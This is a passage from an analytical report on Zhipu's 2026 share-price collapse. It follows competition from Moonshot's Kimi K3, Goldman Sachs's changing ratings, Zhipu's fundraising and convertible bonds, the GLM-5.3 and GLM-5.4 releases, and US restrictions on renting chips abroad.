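K3's launch fits the timing much better. Zhipu's losses had been moderate for more than a week of the rout, apart from its bad Friday, but it had a far worse day within hours of the launch. It also fell nearly twice as far as MiniMax on 17 July, which makes sense if investors were reacting to the loss of a technical lead that Zhipu had held and MiniMax had not. JPMorgan had named K3 in June as a risk to watch. On Monday, as Zhipu fell by a fifth, shares in Chinasoft International, which works with Moonshot to sell tokens,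 rose 35%. Some investors were evidently betting on Moonshot rather than giving up on Chinese AI.

However, K3 could not have taken many of Zhipu's customers by then. It cost about twice as much per task, and Moonshot had no capacity for new subscribers. 张 suggests that companies paying for Zhipu's API might run K3 on their own machines instead, but Moonshot did not plan to release the weights until 27 July, and few companies had the hardware. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI's Cost Advantage Keeps Growing, UBS Securities Says* quotes a UBS analyst, Xiong, who thought that a shortage of computing power limited Chinese developers' revenue more than any lack of demand did. In such a market, a developer can lose its lead and still sell everything it can produce. Zhipu's ARR kept rising, reaching $1.6 billion by the end of August.

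杨 instead attributes Monday's fall mainly to the shares released from lock-up on 8 July. At HK$890.50 the cornerstone investors were still up 666%, which gave them a strong reason to sell, but there is little evidence that they did. 杨 names none that had sold, and all 11 had said they were in no hurry to sell. They had also been free to sell for seven trading days before K3 appeared, and the shares rose on the first of those days.

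Trading volume does not suggest heavy selling of the released shares either. Investors traded HK$11.1 billion of Zhipu shares on Monday. If the price stayed between Friday's close and Monday's, that was 10 to 12.5 million shares, or 16–20% of the roughly 63 million that were no longer locked up. On 18 June, when the price was rising sharply, investors traded 28% of a much smaller float. The placement investors may have been more eager to sell than the cornerstone investors, since they had no lock-up and were losing money, but there is no direct evidence of that.

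By 16 July, before anyone outside Moonshot had used K3, Zhipu's shares had already fallen 48% from their peak. Scarcity best explains how the price had become so high. 张, whose title calls Kimi "only the fuse", argues that investors had paid extra because few Zhipu shares could be traded and because Zhipu and MiniMax were the only Chinese model developers whose shares they could buy.

Over the weekend between the two falls, Chinese media reported that Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong, perhaps within six months, at a valuation of $30 billion. DeepSeek was seeking money at a valuation of about $71 billion and might list in 2027. The Moonshot news explains Monday's fall at least as well as the lock-up does, because it was new. Even so, Zhipu looked cheaper than Moonshot. Moonshot's proposed valuation was 100 times its June ARR of $300 million, while Zhipu had fallen to about 53 times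 its reported ARR of $1 billion.

MiniMax gives a rough idea of how much was specific to Zhipu. Both companies faced the same falling market, the same new competitor and the same prospect of more listings. MiniMax lost about 25% over the two days and Zhipu lost 42%:

$$\frac{1-0.425}{1-0.246} \approx 0.76$$

An investor who had owned Zhipu instead of MiniMax therefore ended up about 24% worse off. This comparison can't isolate the effect of Zhipu losing its lead, because MiniMax had already dropped sharply before K3 and may have had less room to fall. Most likely, K3 triggered Zhipu's fall and the scarcity premium made it so large.

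### Goldman adds a third stage

Goldman published a note on K3 on 18 July. According to 赵, the bank argued that Chinese developers were moving from competing on cost efficiency towards pricing power, and took K3's blended price of $2.30, the highest yet for a Chinese model, as the main sign. Goldman's 10 July report had described only two stages, cost efficiency and then intelligence.

The full sequence appeared in English on 21 July in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, a South China Morning Post article by Liu (2026) that The Korea Times (2026) reprinted. Liu wrote that Goldman saw China progressing from cost efficiency to stronger intelligence and, with K3, to a greater ability to charge for performance near the frontier. The often-repeated three stages are therefore Liu's paraphrase, not a quotation from Goldman, although the idea of the third stage does go back to the note of 18 July.

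Morgan Stanley called K3 an "all-round catch-up" in scale, performance and pricing, and Bernstein thought it showed that China's leading developers could keep pace with America's.

K3 is better evidence for Chinese pricing power than GLM-5.2 was. Goldman had estimated that Zhipu kept only 10–20% of GLM-5.2's price after running costs. Moonshot charged 2.6 times as much per token for K3, which has only about 1.25 times as many active parameters, so the computation for each token should cost only slightly more. K3 also needs more memory, but the added cost probably doesn't use up the whole price difference. Moonshot's daily sales still rose at least sixfold after the launch, Tech星球 reports.

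Customers had reasons other than low cost to pay for K3. Dolphin Research put its cost per task at $0.95, only 9% less than the $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's tokens were much cheaper than Sol's, but it needed more of them to finish a job, and it was slower. This supports Goldman's claim that customers will pay for a capable Chinese model, but undermines the other half of the July argument, that such a model costs a fraction of its American equivalent. Some of the early demand may also have come from curious developers who looked only at the price per token. The sales figures cover only a few days during a shortage of computing power, so it is unclear from them how long Moonshot could keep charging so much.

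K3 was mostly bad news for Zhipu. Its blended price, one of Goldman's measures of pricing power, was higher than GLM-5.2's, and so was its Arena rating for coding. Goldman read the falls in Zhipu and MiniMax shares as a sign that investors doubted how long any Chinese developer could stay ahead. Among the model developers, it continued to prefer MiniMax because it thought MiniMax's shares had more room to rise, according to The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment*.

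A short lead is a serious problem for a company that spends as much as Zhipu. Dolphin Research estimated that developers could now charge extra for a new model for only three months, down from 12, and GLM-5.2 had led the open models for about five weeks. An ARR of $1 billion gives Zhipu about $83 million a month in revenue. Dolphin expected its gross margin to fall below 30% in 2026, which would leave at most $25 million a month for research and other expenses. Zhipu planned to spend the placement money at about $230 million a month. The gross profit from a month in the lead would therefore cover roughly three days of that spending, although some customers stay when a better model appears.

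Zhipu still had some advantages over Moonshot. 张 notes that GLM-5.2 ran on eight makes of Chinese AI chip from the day of its release. This matters to government buyers that must use domestic hardware, and Moonshot had not publicly matched it. K3's price also gave Zhipu room to charge more for its next model, which Goldman expected in the second half of the year. If a lead lasts only weeks, Zhipu could soon regain it.

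At HK$890.50 a share, Zhipu was worth about $53 billion, the same as in late April, although its reported ARR had grown sharply since then. It was still expensive compared with the American leaders. 张 valued OpenAI at 34 times ARR and Anthropic at 16 times, and thought Zhipu would offer a margin of safety at 30 times or less. On $1 billion of ARR, 30 times would be about HK$505 a share, 43% below Monday's close.

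## August to December 2026: higher sales forecasts, a lower share price and a Goldman upgrade

After the July crash, Zhipu's sales grew faster than Goldman Sachs had expected, but its shares kept falling. Between early July and early December, Goldman roughly doubled its forecast of Zhipu's year-end ARR, from about $1.5 billion to $3.2 billion, while the share price fell by 83%. Investors went from paying about 80 times the forecast ARR to about 7 times.

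| Date | Share price (HK$) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | about 2,030 | Last close before Goldman's first report on Zhipu |
| 20 July | 890.50 | Second trading day after Kimi K3 |
| 11 September | about 793 | Last close before Zhipu raises HK$39.3 billion |
| 14 September | 721 | First close after the announcement |
| 2 October | about 626.50 | Last close before Goldman's upgrade |
| 5 October | 665 | Goldman moves to Buy |
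| 6 October | about 720 | Reports of revenue sharing with Amazon |
| 13 November | 412.20 (early afternoon) | |
| 20 November | 323.60 (morning) | The day after a new US chip rule takes effect |
| 7 December | about 344 | |

### Goldman's notes of late July and August

In late July Goldman suggested that Moonshot and Zhipu could charge cloud companies for hosting their models. The weights would stay public, and only companies reselling access would pay. MiniMax's licence already required commercial users to agree terms, so Dina gave Goldman too much credit when she described these "paid weights" as the open-source movement's first real answer to how it makes money.

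In a note on 3 August, Keung's team raised its forecast of the Chinese model industry's combined ARR at the end of 2026 from $10 billion to $13 billion. It also raised its revenue estimates for Zhipu by 35% and for MiniMax by 22–64%, according to Wallstreetcn. The team expected industry ARR of $125 billion in 2030, about ten times the 2026 figure. The article calls this a 25-fold increase, but that multiple applies to annual revenue, which starts from only about $5 billion in 2026 because most of the year's growth comes late.

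The note repeated July's contrast between a DeepSeek moment and a Zhipu moment, although Kimi K3 had already been out for more than two weeks and Goldman's own 18 July note had treated it as a further step.

Goldman still expected the industry to lose money until 2030. It put the gross margin on API sales at 20–30%, above the 10–20% it had estimated in July for the best Chinese text models. On revenue of $5 billion, that margin implies direct costs of $3.5–4 billion. Goldman expected the industry to spend $7 billion on running models, so almost half of that probably went to chatbots and other free services.

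Figures from OpenRouter for the week ending 2 August give some support to the idea that customers would pay more for GLM-5.2. Measured by tokens, it was only fifth, with 2.89 trillion, while DeepSeek's small V4 Flash had 7.22 trillion and V4 Pro had 3.28 trillion. At Goldman's blended price of $0.90, however, GLM-5.2's users spent around $2.6 million that week:

$$2.89 \text{ million} \times \$0.90 \approx \$2.6 \text{ million}$$

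(The first number is in trillions of tokens, or millions of millions.) The same calculation gives $0.6 million for V4 Pro and at most about $1.1 million for V4 Flash, if output made up 5% of Flash's tokens. People were spending more on GLM-5.2 than on the two DeepSeek models together, despite using far less of it. But some of that money went to hosts other than Zhipu, and $2.6 million a week is small compared with the ARR that Zhipu was about to report.

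### GLM-5.3 and the half-year results

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 29 days after Moonshot announced K3. According to Unsloth's *GLM 5.3 GGUF*, a compressed version for people who run the model themselves, GLM-5.3 uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from further training. Its tokens should therefore cost about as much to produce as GLM-5.2's. The model card describes GLM-5.3 as much better at complex coding and long tasks, and as the most capable open-weight model for coding.

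Independent tests partly support that description. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on a cybersecurity index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. CAISI's comparison had implied a lag of about four months for GLM-5.2 in the same field. The two organisations used different tests, so the results do not establish that Zhipu had fallen further behind, but they give no sign that it was catching up.

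Zhipu published its half-year results on 31 August. Revenue for the six months to June was RMB 954 million, up 399.7% on a year earlier, and the loss attributable to shareholders was RMB 2.07 billion, according to 东方财富网's *智谱(02513)盘中跌超10% 成交额超32亿港元* (2026). Revenue was almost a third higher than in the whole of 2025, and the loss was more than twice revenue.

The $1.6 billion ARR it gave for August was more striking. That works out to about $133 million, or roughly RMB 900 million, for the month, so Zhipu sold nearly as much in August as in the first half of the year. In June the broker Guolian Minsheng had forecast revenue of RMB 2.9 billion for 2026. The first half and August together brought in about RMB 1.85 billion, so little more than one further month like August would reach that figure, even without counting July. Jefferies warned that August had been unusually strong, but even at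 half that pace Zhipu would pass the forecast before the end of the year.

On 5 September, less than two months after Goldman used the phrase "Zhipu moment", Caixin Weekly published a special report under a headline announcing the arrival of the "Kimi moment". The report appears among the related articles in 财新网's *智谱融资393亿港元 7月以来第二次募资* (2026). Investor interest also seems to have shifted towards Moonshot, Kimi's developer. In early October Moonshot was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $50 billion, up from the $30 billion reported in July. Zhipu was then worth about $45 billion, although Goldman believed it had the highest ARR of any Chinese model developer.

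### Raising another HK$39.3 billion

On 13 September, two months after its last placement, Zhipu announced it would raise about HK$39.3 billion. It sold 21.97 million new shares at HK$714 each, 10% below the previous close, for HK$15.7 billion. The rest came from convertible bonds with a face value of RMB 20.14 billion, or about $3 billion. The shares fell 9.1% the next day to HK$721, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement* (2026). By early October they had fallen as low as HK$594, 80% below their June peak.

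A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a price set in advance. Zhipu's bonds pay no interest and fall due on 16 September 2027. Until then, holders can swap them for new shares at HK$892.50 each, up to a total of 26.37 million shares. Ignoring changes in exchange rates, the bonds will be worth this much to their holders when they fall due, where $P$ is the share price:

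$$26.37 \text{ million} \times \max(892.50,\ P)$$

If the share price is above HK$892.50, holders will take the shares and existing shareholders will own less of the company. If it is lower, holders will ask for their money back, and Zhipu will have to pay about HK$23.5 billion in cash.

Someone who owned 1% of Zhipu in August owned 0.955% after Zhipu issued the new shares, and would own about 0.906% if all the bonds became shares. Between the June peak and December, the share price fell 88%. Zhipu's share count rose from 445.8 million to 487.6 million over the same period, which by itself would lower the value of each share by less than 9%. These figures don't support the claim in 金融界's *暴跌80%后迎来8%大反弹！* (2026) that dilution was a key reason for the collapse in the share price.

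Dilution may have done more harm indirectly. Each sale added shares to a market that had been short of them and showed investors how fast Zhipu was spending. In September, Zhipu disclosed that it had used up its listing proceeds and nearly 35% of the July money, or about HK$11 billion in two months. That was HK$5.5 billion a month, compared with the roughly HK$1.8 billion a month implied by its original plan to spend the July money by the end of 2027. The company said its spending had risen faster than it expected.

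If Zhipu kept using cash at that rate, the money left from July and the new HK$39.3 billion would last about 11 months, until shortly before the bonds fall due. The money will probably last longer. Goldman estimated Zhipu's research spending in the second half of 2026 at an annual rate of $1.3 billion, so the $1.4 billion Zhipu used in two months cannot have been ordinary research costs alone. Repaying loans, one of the stated purposes of the July placement, or paying for computing capacity in advance could explain the difference, and neither would recur every month.

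The bonds have become more of a burden since September. They were still unconverted at the end of November, according to Z.AI Co., Ltd.'s monthly return, *智谱:股份發行人證券變動的月報表2026年11月* (2026). At HK$344, the shares would have to rise by about 160% before bondholders would gain by converting. Zhipu agreed to the terms when its shares cost more than twice as much. To repay the bonds by selling shares at HK$344, it would need to issue about 68 million, or 14% of its existing shares, instead of the 26 million it planned on. It would not need to do this if it kept enough cash or could borrow again.

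Zhipu said it would put about 60% of the September money into research, including training, computing resources and models that can train themselves. Another 15% would go to expansion and acquisitions, and 25% to working capital and strengthening its finances. According to Yicai Global, this was Zhipu's third major financing of the year, and it had yet to raise the RMB 15 billion planned for Shanghai.

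### Goldman moves to Buy

On 5 October Goldman raised its rating on Zhipu from Neutral to Buy and set a 12-month target of HK$1,560. The target was 149% above the last closing price, according to 东方财富网's *高盛将智谱公司港股评级从中性上调至买入 目标价为1560港元* (2026). It was 17% below July's HK$1,880.

The upgrade was mostly due to the lower share price. Zhipu's shares had fallen 69% since the day before Goldman's July report. If Goldman had kept its old price target, the potential gain would have been 200%, giving it even more reason to rate the shares Buy. Goldman's view of the business had improved in some ways, but it had cut its valuation from about $110 billion to $98 billion.

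Goldman gave four reasons for the upgrade, according to 中金在线. The first was that Zhipu had clearer ways of earning money. Goldman raised its forecast of year-end ARR from $2.7 billion to $3.2 billion, above the company's latest goal of $3 billion. It cited strong demand for tokens and new commercial terms with Chinese and international cloud companies from October. It expected those terms to add high-margin revenue.

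Second, Zhipu had raised almost $10 billion during the year, including its listing. Goldman expected this to pay for a large increase in computing capacity, half for training and half for serving customers. Third, Goldman thought Zhipu's efficient models would earn better margins and make the whole company profitable in 2029, a year before it expected the industry to be. Fourth, Zhipu had made progress with the software that surrounds a model and lets it do office work. Goldman thought Chinese models had become intelligent enough to act as "virtual employees" at a competitive cost.

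The bank also raised its revenue forecasts for 2026–2028 by 3–12%, which makes the lower valuation harder to explain. New shares account for part of the lower target per share, but not for the lower value of the whole company. One possible reason is in the multiples that Goldman quoted. It put Zhipu at 12 times the ARR it expected for the end of 2026 and 10 times the figure for 2027. For the same company value, the ratio of the two multiples gives the expected growth:

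$$\frac{12}{10} = 1.2$$

So ARR would grow by only about 20% in 2027. July's multiples of 80 and 40 had implied that it would double, and the October multiples for MiniMax, 9 and 6, imply growth of 50%. The 2027 figure may be an average for the year rather than a year-end level, in which case growth would be faster. If not, Goldman now expected much of Zhipu's growth to come a year earlier, and less growth after that.

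Goldman's optimistic case was worth HK$2,500 a share and its pessimistic one HK$510, which was 19% below the market price. This looked like an attractive bet. If the central and pessimistic cases had been the only possible outcomes, the market price would have made sense only if investors put the chance of the pessimistic one at

$$\frac{1560-626.5}{1560-510} \approx 89\%$$

This calculation leaves out the return investors want for waiting a year, which would lower the figure somewhat. By 7 December the shares were a third below even the pessimistic case and 45% below their last price before the upgrade. For its range, Goldman assumed Zhipu would take between 14% and 33% of Chinese model developers' revenue in 2030. Investors had evidently come to expect a smaller market share, a smaller industry, lower margins or a longer wait.

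The bank did list reasons for caution, including fiercer competition, the dilution since July, the shares due for release in January and worries about data retention in ZCode, Zhipu's coding application. In July Goldman had counted data from real programming work as an advantage, because such data could improve the next model. Customers who object to Zhipu keeping their data would limit that advantage.

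### What Amazon and Cursor added

Much of the excitement about Zhipu in early October came from announcements by two American companies, Amazon and Cursor. Only Amazon's reportedly included a share of revenue.

金融界 reported on 6 October that Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, had added GLM-5.3 and agreed to share revenue with Zhipu based on usage. Zhipu was negotiating similar arrangements with other foreign cloud companies. Its shares rose about 8% that day. GLM-5.2's MIT licence had allowed Amazon to host it without paying. If Amazon now pays for GLM-5.3, Zhipu must either have changed its terms or be supplying something beyond the weights, such as early access or engineering support.

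The arrangement is close to what Goldman had proposed in July, and it is the best evidence that a developer can charge for an open model that another company runs. How much money it brings in is another matter. Suppose that Zhipu received 15% of a blended price of $0.90, or 13.5 cents per million tokens. To provide the whole $500 million by which Goldman raised its ARR forecast, cloud companies would have to sell

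$$\frac{\$500 \text{ million}}{365 \times \$0.135} \approx 10 \text{ million}$$

million tokens a day, which is 10 trillion. That is about 25 times GLM-5.2's daily use on OpenRouter in early August. A business the size of Amazon's could perhaps reach such volumes in time, but probably not within three months. More of the increase in the forecast must have come from Zhipu's own sales.

Cursor, a coding tool popular with professional programmers, began offering GLM-5.3 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. 中国基金报's *全球大模型第一股，大涨* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 42.6% on Cursor's own programming test, CursorBench 4.0, the best result for an open-weight model. The article mentions no revenue-sharing agreement with Cursor.

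A company whose business depends on choosing good coding models has little reason to flatter Zhipu, so its test is useful evidence of GLM's quality. The test is weaker evidence of Zhipu's income, because programmers who can choose among models can drop GLM as soon as a better one appears. The same article reported that the German company Aleph Alpha had disclosed using GLM in its new model, Kolibri. This also suggests that GLM is good, but an open licence can allow such use without payment.

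Goldman estimated that about 80% of Zhipu's third-quarter revenue came from China. Foreign cloud companies therefore mattered mainly to its growth, and the case for buying the shares still depended on Chinese customers.

### GLM-5.4 and its repeated layers

Zhipu announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November, although Goldman's note dates the announcement to the 24th. The model has about 750 billion parameters, roughly as many as GLM-5.2, but it uses some of them twice for each token.

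A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers that gradually refine it. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, each layer runs once. A loop transformer sends the hidden state through one group of layers several times before moving on:

$$h_{k+1} = F_\theta(h_k), \qquad k = 0, 1, \ldots, K-1$$

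Here $h_k$ is the hidden state after $k$ passes, $F$ is the group of repeated layers, and $\theta$ is their weights, which stay the same on every pass. In GLM-5.4, $K$ is 2, according to *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026).

If a model has 80 layers and repeats the middle 40, each token goes through 120 layers' worth of computation, 50% more than before, but the weights take up no more memory. Zhipu argues that large software projects, mechanical design and long chains of reasoning need more thinking for each token, not more stored knowledge. This design should suit customers who run GLM on their own servers, since many would not have room for a model as large as K3.

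A looped model's extra computation costs money, and the model in the example would have to use a third fewer tokens per task just to keep the computing cost unchanged. Goldman described the added cost of GLM-5.4 as moderate and said the model reasoned better and wrote less. If that holds in ordinary use, it would address one of GLM-5.2's main weaknesses, the large number of tokens it used for each task.

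Other researchers had tried loops before, so the technique is not a secret that could give Zhipu a long lead. Maier traces it to the Universal Transformer of 2018 and notes that later looped models showed gains at small scale. Three days before GLM-5.4 came out, the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times.

Zhipu also offered little evidence at the launch. It claimed "intelligence levels comparable to 2T-3T parameter models", meaning models with two to three trillion parameters, but published no benchmark scores for GLM-5.4. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, tried a favourite informal test, asking the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and found the result about as good as GLM-5.3's. One drawing is very weak evidence of programming ability, though anyone could inspect it.

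Zhipu also held back the weights, saying it would release them after "necessary safety hardening". It has good reason to be careful, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks involving working exploits. The delay also helps Zhipu commercially, because no other host can undercut it until it publishes the weights. At launch, Zhipu offered the model only to Coding Plan subscribers. With GLM-5.2, subscribers had exclusive access for three days.

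Goldman saw GLM-5.4 as a trial run for a model about four times as large, with the same design and roughly three trillion parameters, which it expected from Zhipu before the end of 2026. Moonshot's K3 had 2.8 trillion, and MiniMax introduced M4, an open model of about three trillion, in early December, according to 每日经济新闻's *香港恒生指数收跌1.17%，恒生科技指数跌1.38%* (2026). Goldman's July argument had rested partly on small Chinese models performing nearly as well as much larger American ones. By the end of the year, all three developers had built or planned models several times the size of GLM-5.2, and the cost advantage of smaller models was shrinking.

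### The American rule on rented chips

Bigger models need more chips. Chinese developers could not freely buy the best Nvidia chips, but they had been able to rent time on them in other countries. On 19 November the United States made this harder. A new rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

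Goldman argued that Zhipu was better protected than its competitors because it did all its training and earned most of its revenue in China. The bank expected the tighter supply to push Chinese developers away from making models as large as possible and towards efficiency, shared resources and domestic technology. GLM-5.4 fits the predicted shift from size to efficiency, but the three-trillion-parameter model that Goldman expected within weeks fits it less well.

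Zhipu does not use foreign data centres for training, so losing access to them would hurt it less than Moonshot, which might lose a lot. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. Slower releases from Moonshot would greatly benefit Zhipu, whose lead had disappeared within weeks in July.

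However, training in China also limits Zhipu to the chips it can get there. In July, people in the industry told Asia Society that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. The rule removes an advantage that some of Zhipu's Chinese competitors had, but doesn't help Zhipu catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI. It could also raise the cost of serving foreign customers if Zhipu rents computers abroad to do so.

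Investors did not treat Zhipu as a winner. Its shares were down 10% at HK$323.60 the morning after the rule took effect, according to 东方财富网's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026), which gave no cause. The rule cannot explain the longer decline, because the shares had already lost about half their value between 6 October and the close on 19 November.

### Zhipu's place among open models in December

In early December, Moonshot again had the best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to match scores that closed models had reached. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

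Zhipu therefore no longer had the leading open model overall, the position that had supported its share price in June and Goldman's argument in July. It was still strong in its chosen fields, with GLM-5.3 having the best open-weight scores on Epoch's cybersecurity index and, in early October, on Cursor's programming test. GLM-5.4 could change the ranking once its weights are public and outsiders have tested it. MiniMax's M4, which appeared at about the same time as Raschka's comparison, could also change it.

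Open models as a group had done well. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* found that no open model closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, well over a year after that model came out. DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. A lag of three months is much shorter, though the comparisons use different tests and public benchmarks tend to overstate open models' performance. Goldman's claim that Chinese models were approaching the frontier had held up well, although Zhipu was not the company that had come closest.

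### The price in December and the January share release

Zhipu's shares remained volatile. On 1 December they rose more than 10% in the morning after Deutsche Bank began covering the company with a Buy rating, according to 上海证券报's *智谱盘中涨超10% 德银首予“买入”评级* (2026). The next morning they fell more than 10%. On 4 December they were up 20% soon after the market opened, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026), but closed just over 2% higher. MiniMax, whose new model had set off the rally, closed 17% higher.

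Zhipu's shares rose as much as 16% on 8 December and were trading at HK$377.60 late in the morning, up 9.9%, according to 金融界's *智谱盘中涨超16% 智谱近期发布GLM-5.4* (2026). That implies a previous close of about HK$344 and a company value of around HK$168 billion ($21 billion). Investors who bought at the listing in January had still nearly tripled their money. In its November note, Goldman kept its target at HK$1,560, about four and a half times the market price.

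The shortage of shares that had magnified the June surge had eased considerably by then. Two placements and the end of the cornerstone investors' lock-up had raised the number of shares free to trade from about 17 million to 85 million, or 17% of the company. 金融界's October figure of 43 million leaves out both placements. An order of a given size should now move the price only about a fifth as far as in June. Swings of 10% in a morning suggest that investors also disagreed deeply about what the company was worth, or that many of the 85 million shares rarely changed hands.

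After 7 January 2027, investors who owned Zhipu before its listing will be able to sell about 178 million shares, worth HK$61 billion at the 7 December price. That is twice as many as could trade in December, and it would bring the tradable total to 263 million, or 54% of the company. The remaining 225 million are not listed on the exchange. If the early investors sold a tenth of their newly released shares, they would put nearly 18 million on the market, almost as many as in the September placement.

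The share price need not fall when the lock-up ends in January. It rose on the day the cornerstone investors' lock-up ended in July. The holders who will be free to sell in January include Meituan and the venture capital firm Legend Capital, which invested before the listing. They have waited longer than the cornerstone investors had, and some have to return money to their own investors. But the price has fallen 88% from its peak, and holders who believe Goldman's forecasts have a reason to keep their shares.
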